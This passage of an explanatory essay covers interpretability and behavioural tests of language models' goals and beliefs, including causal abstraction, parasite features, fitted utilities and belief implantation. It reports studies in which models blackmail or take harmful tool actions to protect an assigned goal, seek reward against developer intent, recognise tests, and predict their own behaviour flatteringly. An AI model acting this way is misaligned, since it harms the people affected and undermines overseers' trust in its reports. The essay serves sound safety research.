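To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change it. The crudest change is to delete part of the network, but the result can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing therefore probably disrupted other circuits. Language models can also partly compensate for missing components. Even a clear effect shows only that a component matters, not what it does.

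Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give matching results under matching interventions. In the usual intervention, called an interchange, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the activations from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers whether a + b is greater than c. The hypothesis is that it calculates S = a + b, holds S in an identifiable part of a middle layer, and then compares S with c. Let the base input be a = 2, b = 3, c = 7, and the source input a = 4, b = 4, c = 12. The right answer to both is "no", because 5 is not greater than 7 and 8 is not greater than 12. If the hypothesis is correct, copying the activations that hold S from the source run into the base run should make the network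 compare 8 with 7 and answer "yes".

| What the copied part really holds | Comparison after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4 + 4 > 7 | yes |
| a alone | 4 + 3 > 7 | no |
| b alone | 2 + 4 > 7 | no |
| All three numbers | 4 + 4 > 12 | no |
| The final answer | none; "no" comes from the source | no |
| Nothing the network uses | 2 + 3 > 7 | no |

An output of "no" would refute the hypothesis that this part holds the sum. An output of "yes" would be good evidence for it, and predicting "yes" is risky in the way Popper wanted, because the network doesn't answer "yes" to either input alone and most rival hypotheses predict "no".

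Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the network and the simple causal model give the same output after the same swap. Researchers have to choose the pairs with some care, because a swap that shouldn't change the answer tests very little.

Even 100% accuracy across every possible swap doesn't show that the network has already added a and b. The copied part might still hold them separately, because swapping both numbers has the same effect on the answer as swapping their sum. A perfect score shows only that the part contains enough to determine a + b and that the network relies on it.

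In real networks, a single neuron will rarely hold just the sum, S. Suppose one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c, with values of 12 and −2 in the base run and 20 and −4 in the source run. Copying either neuron from the source run into the base run would change both S and c. To change only S, researchers can convert the two neurons to S (half their sum) and c (half their difference), replace the base run's S of 5 with the source run's 8, leave c at 7, and convert back, which sets the neurons to 15 and 1. This conversion is an alignment map, written φ, the function that ties the variables of the simple causal model to parts of the activations. It has to be reversible so that researchers can return to ordinary activations after the swap.

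Nobody knows the right map φ in advance. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, starts with a flexible φ and trains it until swaps give the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers therefore fit φ to the hypothesis they are testing, so the severity of the test depends on how flexible φ is.

### Maps that can match anything

With unlimited freedom, there is no test left. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

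1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. No layer loses information about which input the network received.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

All five are fairly mild. The second, for example, almost always holds for transformers with random weights if one ignores rounding.

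The a + b network shows roughly how this is possible. Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input and assign any value of any variable to it. Some activations produce "yes" and others "no", so φ can also map each swapped combination to activations that yield the predicted output. A different algorithm first calculates c − a and then checks whether b is larger. It gives the same answers as the a + b algorithm but predicts different results for swaps of its own intermediate value. An unrestricted φ will confirm it just as completely, even in a network that actually adds a to b first. A score of 100% is therefore guaranteed before the experiment, which is the same complaint Popper made about Adler's theory.

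Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps to test whether researchers could find the ones that the theorem proves exist. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With the most complex maps, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random and there was no learned algorithm to find.

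The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm checks the order of the names. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% on models with random weights, whatever their size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

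The maps had limits. On the vector task, one algorithm that copied the first vector stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small. More importantly, the sentence map had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. Held-out inputs can therefore expose some empty matches, provided they differ enough from the training inputs that memorization does not help. On the vector task, fresh inputs of the same kind had not exposed the match with a random network.

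### Linear maps and parasite features

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and mix activations but can't look up individual inputs. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, which suggests that the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But this remedy assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks don't always do so. Researchers therefore risk missing real variables if they allow only linear maps and finding imaginary ones if they allow non-linear maps. The paper calls this the non-linear representation dilemma and offers no principled way to choose.

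*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can find imaginary variables too. The trick is to join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that controls the output. Return to the inert neuron g, which is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Suppose that another direction, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. A researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs, using the linear map

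u = g, v = n − 2g

For "the man", u = −1 and v = 1. The researcher changes u to +1, its value for "the woman", and leaves v unchanged. Converting back gives n = v + 2u = 3, and the model now prefers "are". The hypothesis appears to pass, although gender never influenced the verb. The map created the connection by defining v so that changing g while holding v fixed also changes n.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that such maps exist whenever the two directions are suitably strong and the inputs are well enough separated, and prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. They also trained maps in a real model, Pythia with a billion weights, to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs. Rotations had some effect, but maps that added a linear transformation of just two coordinates had a much stronger and more consistent effect.

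Unlike that implausible hypothesis, the paper's other example had been seriously proposed, in a benchmark for interpretability methods. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and the proposal was that language models might represent the carry as a separate variable. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. If it represents the carry this way, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't reliably produce this change, but the slightly richer maps could.

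By the usual standard, the researchers had found the carry. They then moved activations around in the two-dimensional space that the map had picked out, and found that the direction separating carries from non-carries was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. When they repeated this with a genuine rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions could be aligned. Deleting the two-dimensional space lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same type of map could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if it had found the mechanism for carrying.

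The small loss of accuracy is not conclusive, because models can compensate for deleted parts. The paper's definition of a parasite also rests on an informal idea of when two directions are "causally independent". Still, a map that can make a carry worth almost any amount is poor evidence that the model treats the carry as worth ten.

### Better measures and clearer limits

A different score might be less misleading than interchange accuracy. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) tests more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, an old computer processor and a transformer built to carry out a known program. The paper also reports six small experiments in which an explanation contained a deliberate error,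 and interchange accuracy detected the error in two of them.

Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six errors. It compares intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it tests the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Without that second test, it missed two of the six. In the a + b example, researchers would add noise to every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the answers changed, the hypothesis would be incomplete.

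For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough, but rare errors took more to find. If a wrong explanation differs from the right one in a fraction p of cases, the chance of missing every such case in n random tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Finding the error in an explanation of a model's goal that fails once in 10,000 situations would therefore take about 30,000 tests, drawn from a population that includes the situations where it fails.

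Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't stop anyone from making a map complicated enough to pass. They wrote the benchmark's maps by hand, so the results provide little evidence about maps that a search has fitted to a hypothesis.

Work on identifiability studies which differences between maps matter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers representations in which each concept occupies its own block of coordinates. It proves that researchers can rewrite the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, and reorder the blocks, without damaging any causal abstraction built on them. Every other change damages at least one such abstraction. For example, take two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂, and replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into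 y₁, so an intervention on one concept depends on the value of the other.

The map in the gender example makes this kind of change, because v mixes gender with number. The theorem distinguishes a harmless freedom from a dangerous one, but it starts from blocks already assigned to concepts. In a language model, researchers are usually still trying to discover that assignment.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They alter parts of each network that seem irrelevant to a task, producing many variants, and check whether the variants' activations reveal which network they came from. If not, the two networks probably work in the same way. On a task with six known algorithms, pairs of networks that shared an algorithm received high scores. Pairs that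 used different algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but its results may be wrong if they misjudge which parts are irrelevant.

### A claim about a goal that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures. One example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same picture after experimenters randomized the network's weights. Leavitt and Morcos recommended stating hypotheses that could fail, and they showed how to strengthen a vague one in steps. The same steps can be applied to the hypothesis that a particular direction in a network's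 activations encodes the model's goal.

| Version | Claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | This direction encodes the model's goal | "Encodes" could mean almost anything |
| Weak | A probe can find a direction that separates runs in which the model pursues the goal from other runs | The model may not use it, and many directions might do as well |
| Average | Removing the direction makes the model pursue the goal less | Removal may simply damage the model |
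| Strong | A specified change along the direction redirects the model to a specified new outcome, and the same change along comparison directions does not | Depends on the map and the choice of inputs |

Goals create a difficulty that a + b did not. An interchange needs two inputs on which the variable has different values, but a goal fixed by training has the same value on every input, so there is nothing to swap. Researchers can instead test something that the goal should produce, such as the place an agent is heading for. (With a language model, they could compare prompts that assign different goals, but that would test goals the model adopts on request.)

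In the maze game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse earned its reward by reaching cheese that was usually in the same corner. Someone might claim that two directions in a middle layer of the network represent the mouse's destination, and that the destination is wherever the cheese is. The table gives a test that could show the claim is false, using example numbers.

| Fixed in advance | Choice for the maze |
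|---|---|
| Map | A rotation onto two directions in one named layer, fitted on 500 mazes and then frozen |
| Intervention | Copy the two coordinates between runs in the same maze with the cheese in different places |
| Held-out inputs | New mazes, with the cheese in places that never occurred during fitting |
| Prediction | In at least 80% of swaps, the mouse goes to where the cheese was in the source run, although no cheese is there now |
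| Failing result | The mouse goes to its own cheese or to the corner in more than 20% of swaps |
| Comparisons | The same fitting procedure fails on an untrained network, and fails when the researchers replace the cheese's position with something irrelevant, such as the color of the walls |

If the mouse is heading for the corner, its destination is the same in both runs and a faithful swap changes nothing. The comparison with wall color guards against parasite features. A procedure that can make wall color steer the mouse could also have made the cheese's position steer it, even if the mouse was never pursuing the cheese. The held-out mazes matter because internal features often stop working in new settings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request-refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data and that failed to carry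 over to ordinary web text.

Committing to criteria in advance is practical. Al Zami and colleagues fixed 11 criteria before evaluating a second version of their knowledge direction, and it met all of them. They also reported where other directions failed tests set in advance.

Even a pass would leave some rival explanations possible. If the cheese were the only yellow object in every maze, the mouse might be heading for anything yellow. A failure would refute the claim about these two directions, but not the broader claim that the network represents the goal somewhere, because a defender could always propose another layer or a richer map. The broader claim becomes testable only when its defender specifies which layers and maps are allowed. Each further attempt also needs fresh mazes, because a search through enough layers will eventually find a match by luck.

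## Predicting a model's choices from inferred beliefs and preferences

Researchers can also infer a model's beliefs and preferences from its answers, without examining its activations. They ask many questions, work out which beliefs or preferences would best explain the answers, and check whether these predict the model's answers to other questions. According to one school of philosophy, if the predictions are accurate enough, the model has those beliefs and preferences, whatever is going on inside it.

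### When an attribution could fail

Philosophers call this view interpretationism, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates it with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that if we can predict something's behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for more than good predictions and consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, attribute a belief to a model insofar as doing so helps to explain and predict its behavior. They allow that this may only be a "quasi-belief", a term they take from the philosopher David Chalmers.

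*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this definition is empty if "rational" can mean anything, so researchers can test whether a system has particular beliefs and desires only if they first restrict how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

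With that restriction in place, an attribution fails if it makes wrong predictions about new questions, or if the system answers equivalent questions in ways that no single belief could explain. It is also weaker if a simpler account predicts just as well. For example, "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior, but a description of its switch does so equally well, so attributing a desire to the thermostat adds nothing.

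### One number for each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models in three domains. In one, the model reads a patient's profile, with details such as age and smoking history, and answers questions that depend on whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions will have the higher average result. The researchers asked each model 16 questions about each of the 500 cases in every domain.

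| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | How likely is it that this patient has the disease? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

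The examples in the last three rows are the same decision in different words. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The other versions of these questions also match, at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

The hypothesis is that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, they link it to the answer by

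logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and β > 0

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β. If α = 2.77 and β = 2 for the question with the 20% threshold, this happens at z = 0.2. The model then answers yes about 16% of the time for a patient with z = 0.1, and about 88% of the time for one with z = 0.4. A larger β makes the shift from no to yes sharper as z rises. When the model has to give a probability as a number, the formula assumes that its answers scatter around z itself, which ties z to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

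These restrictions make the hypothesis testable. As Smolin and Wilder point out, one real number could encode any behavior if the functions linking it to the answers were unrestricted. For example, the binary digits of z could record a model's 13 decisions about a case, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that yes, no, yes becomes 0.101. If the function for each question read off the matching digit, any set of answers would fit perfectly, even random ones. The flexible alignment maps of Sutter, Minder and colleagues could match any algorithm for much the same reason. Requiring β to be positive rules out the digit encoding, because a higher z must then make a yes more likely on every question.

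The researchers fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs that a prediction ranks in the right order. Chance is 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower.

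A stricter test asked for predictions about kinds of question that had played no part in the fitting. For this, the researchers used one α and one β for all the decisions with stated terms:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 20%. The researchers fitted this formula on two of the three wordings and predicted answers for the third. They did the same with the three domains, and also tested the formula on a new wording and a new domain together. For the best models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

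Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions of the hypothesis, with two hidden numbers per case or with more flexible curves. Neither predicted noticeably better than the simple version. By the interpretationist's standard, the simple version's success is good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief about these matters.

Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. This counts against the claim that they follow the stated odds. It doesn't refute the claim that they have a single degree of belief, because each question in the main formula has its own α, which can absorb the difference. (A person who dislikes gambling might show the same pattern.)

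Some of the coherence may arise while the model is answering. All the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a strong model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. To see how much the reasoning matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models produce five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between the passages. A belief of this kind depends partly on the particular run as well as on the model's weights, so an observer who infers z from one run may predict another run less well.

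Most of the experiment's prompts state the goal the model should pursue, which avoids the problem of unknown goals. Researchers who want to know what a model itself prefers have no stated goal to work from.

### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, since a model might favor whichever option comes first. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that represent how much the model prefers each outcome, that would account for the choices. Their model treats the utility of an outcome x as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that x beats y is

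P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the square root is 1. The first outcome should then beat the second in Φ(0.8), or 79%, of choices, and the second should beat the third in Φ(0.7), or 76%. The first should beat the third in Φ(1.5), or 93%. If the model usually chose the third over the first instead, its choices would go round in a circle, and no set of utilities could fit them.

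The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the hypothesis has only 1,000 numbers to fit, so it rules out almost every possible pattern of choices. A model that chose at random would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found such circles in under 1% of sets for the largest models. Utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models.

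Fitted utilities can reveal trade-offs that nobody asked about directly. For quantities such as lives saved, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. If the curves for two countries both have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, then saving one person in the country with the higher b is worth as much as saving ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

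Mazeika and colleagues argue that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. In one test, they asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking isn't just an artifact of answering "A" or "B", but the model only has to name a choice. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fits utilities to choices with slightly more at stake, since the model chooses between two tasks and then has to do the one it chose. Neither method tests whether a model would work harder to get an outcome it ranks highly.

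### A ranking that doesn't motivate

People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: the lives of people of different religions, the lives of people from different countries, the lives of different animals, and political policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices.

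The researchers then gave the same models writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. The researchers had three language models judge which entry was better, without showing them what the sponsor had offered. The percentages below exclude ties.

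| Entry expected to differ | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a highly ranked outcome | Written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after an appeal to make a strong effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | Written as a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written with no cause named | 40.5% |

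The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an effect of a few percentage points is possible, but the appeal for effort moved the result by nearly 27 points. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality either.

The result counts strongly against the claim that the models' preference rankings motivate effort, at least for these models and tasks. It doesn't refute the existence of the preferences, if a preference is a stable ranking that predicts choices, because the same models had just shown such rankings. The prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions, and Zhou and Ackerman checked several of them. The appeal for effort showed that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Prompts with highly ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons against the ordinary prompt, which the appeal had beaten, so the models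 weren't already doing their best. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

It is harder to know whether the models took the offers seriously. A model might treat the sponsor as a fiction, or might have learned in training to give every task the same care. The last row of the table shows that the models didn't simply ignore the stated consequences, since their work got worse when it would benefit a harmful cause. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poorer work may have been a partial refusal, which could also be called a preference against harm that does affect effort. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that consequences never influence how well a model works.

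Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because a preference could affect which of two actions a model takes without changing the quality of its prose. They mention earlier work by Katarina Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An interpretationist could therefore attribute to these models only something narrower than an ordinary desire, because a desire should help to predict effort as well as answers.

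### From questionnaires to games

Whether preferences carry over between settings seems to depend on the settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 questionnaire-style tests of preferences with behavior in three games. In each game, a language model and a scripted partner had to balance their own earnings against a shared benefit. The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same formula, given here without a constant factor:

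U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_envE

X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights measure how strongly the model's preferences depend on earnings, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of the earnings weight placed on the partner's earnings.

In one game, each token a player gives away returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. The model loses 0.4 tokens for each one it gives, so if it cares only about the two players' earnings, giving is worthwhile in a single round when θ_a is above one third. If the partner copies the model's last move, each token given now also brings back 0.8 tokens in the next round, so even a purely selfish model will give if it plans ahead. A model that keeps its tokens could be selfish, or it could have failed to plan ahead.

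Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with five features of decision-making, such as how far ahead the model plans and how often it repeats its last move. They can separate some of the explanations for its choices because they assume it decides in one of a limited range of ways, and because they varied the rules and the partner's behavior over 500 scenarios per game. For example, if the model gives to a partner that copies its moves but not to one that ignores them, planning is a better explanation than generosity.

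They tested three models under 24 sets of instructions that described what the model should value. Preferences inferred from the questionnaires did not consistently predict play in the games. However, models of behavior fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. A tested model may have brought the same decision-making habits to each game, as well as the same preferences, so this success can't be credited to preferences alone. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from the writing experiment that inferred preferences never carry over to a new setting. They may carry over when the new setting poses a similar kind of decision.

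### Harm in defense of an assigned goal

Safety researchers have tested what models do when they can preserve a goal only by causing harm. In one well-known test, a model given a goal in its instructions can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) broke this kind of behavior into parts in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, using a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

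They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harmful actions was more severe. From the answers they gave each of 14 goals a score for importance and each of 18 harms a score for severity, with a method similar to that of Mazeika and colleagues. They then paired goals with harms and asked the model to choose between causing the harm and losing the goal. Their prediction was

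log-odds of choosing harm ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

Together, the importance and severity scores accounted for about 56% of the variation in pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. The prediction was almost as good (54%) when the fitting left out every pair that involved a particular goal. The two scores came from questions that never set a goal against a harm, so the preferences carried over to a new kind of choice, though still one between two labeled answers.

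To connect choices with actions, the researchers inserted one of the two answers into the conversation and then asked the model to act by calling a software tool. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after the refusal. Its actions therefore followed the answer already in the conversation, which might reflect a preference or just a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text.

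When the model had no earlier answer to follow, the form of the question mattered a lot. The researchers put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond and how much it had to find out for itself.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Chooses one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
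| Calls one tool | 73.8% |
| Works in a mailbox and is told that only the harmful action will save the goal | 45.3% |
| Works in a mailbox with the relevant messages open | 25.4% |
| Works in a mailbox and has to find the messages | 2.8% |

The last figure is low, but it is only weak evidence that the model preferred to refuse, because 84% of those runs never reached either the harmful action or a refusal. About 13% ended in refusal, and roughly one in six of the runs that reached either outcome was harmful. A model that was better at finding the messages could have a very different rate of harmful actions with the same preferences.

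As in the writing experiment, the ranking was coherent but predicted only some of the model's behavior. Importance and severity predicted which conflicts were more likely to lead to a harmful choice, and the order of the conflicts stayed roughly the same when the researchers added fictional context. But how often the model acted harmfully depended heavily on the setting. Someone who wants to forecast a deployed agent's behavior needs to know both the order and how often harmful choices occur. The goals were assigned in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals the model might have acquired in training.

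### What models say about themselves

It would be much easier to ask a model how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such answers are, using nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure, discrimination and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. One evaluation asks a model questions on many subjects and measures how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers also asked the model to predict this rate for each subject. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual rates would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't track them at all.

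Across twelve models (three counted twice, with and without extra reasoning), the average correlation was only 0.04 when the model had just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it had the exact test questions. To test whether this improvement came from the model's knowledge of itself, the researchers compared its predictions with predictions from sources that had no special connection to it.

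| Source of the prediction, given the exact questions | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |

Each model's predictions about itself fitted other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). So the predictions contain some information, but most of it is about how AI assistants behave in general. This is the same problem as with the thermostat. A model's statement about itself may be roughly right, but a simpler account that doesn't use the model's statements predicts its behavior at least as well.

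Asking about the model itself consistently made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general.

Models predicted their own behavior poorly even on evaluations where most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. On other evaluations the models behaved nearly alike, so generic answers there are unsurprising. In the tests of agents, self-prediction may have been poor partly because the models saw only the start of a long interaction. Larger models didn't predict themselves detectably better, although the confidence interval doesn't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behavior improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so their answers partly described how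 they had behaved before the training.

These results are consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In their study, though, the model was estimating something about a patient or a game, and it used much the same estimate in its decisions. Answering a question such as "How often would you give in to pressure?" requires information about the model's behavior across many conversations, which the model may not have.

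The answer "I would not do that" is therefore poor evidence that a particular model would not do it, and the flattering bias makes the evidence weaker. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that developers who can't test a model directly measure a similar model or ask about AI agents in general. Both methods assume that the model resembles others, so they are least reliable for a model with an unusual goal.

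## Experiments that change what a model believes

When companies train a language model with reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its outputs, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend. It might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even where users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one write the same programs and get the same scores. Researchers similarly couldn't tell which goal the CoinRun agent had learned until they moved the coin.

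Deciding between rival hypotheses requires a crucial experiment, one in which they predict different results. Newton's particle theory, for example, implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. Duhem argued that even such an experiment can't settle the matter alone, because the predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions.

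To separate reward-seeking from obedience, researchers need a case in which the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, and the model must believe this. The easy way is to describe the conflict in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a selected example in which a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may recognize such a conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want. The researchers therefore left the conflict out of the prompt and changed the model's beliefs through further training.

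### Implanting a belief

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which some claim is true. A language model then generates thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, much as it learned from ordinary text in its original training.

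*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deep implanted beliefs go by implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then set tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived. When the researchers put claims in a prompt instead, those claims also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a hybrid method, which uses synthetic documents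 to train a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists.

The technique works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that relied on it, so it is hard to say whether the model believed the law. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes. Højmark and colleagues only need the model to act on the claim in the tasks they set.

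### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the documents convince a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this second case belief transfer, and they saw it in their early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it wrote comprehensions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers also mention a third possibility, that reading so much about comprehensions simply makes them more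 salient to the model.

Their solution is to implant opposite claims about two parties, and to do it twice, in two copies of the same model.

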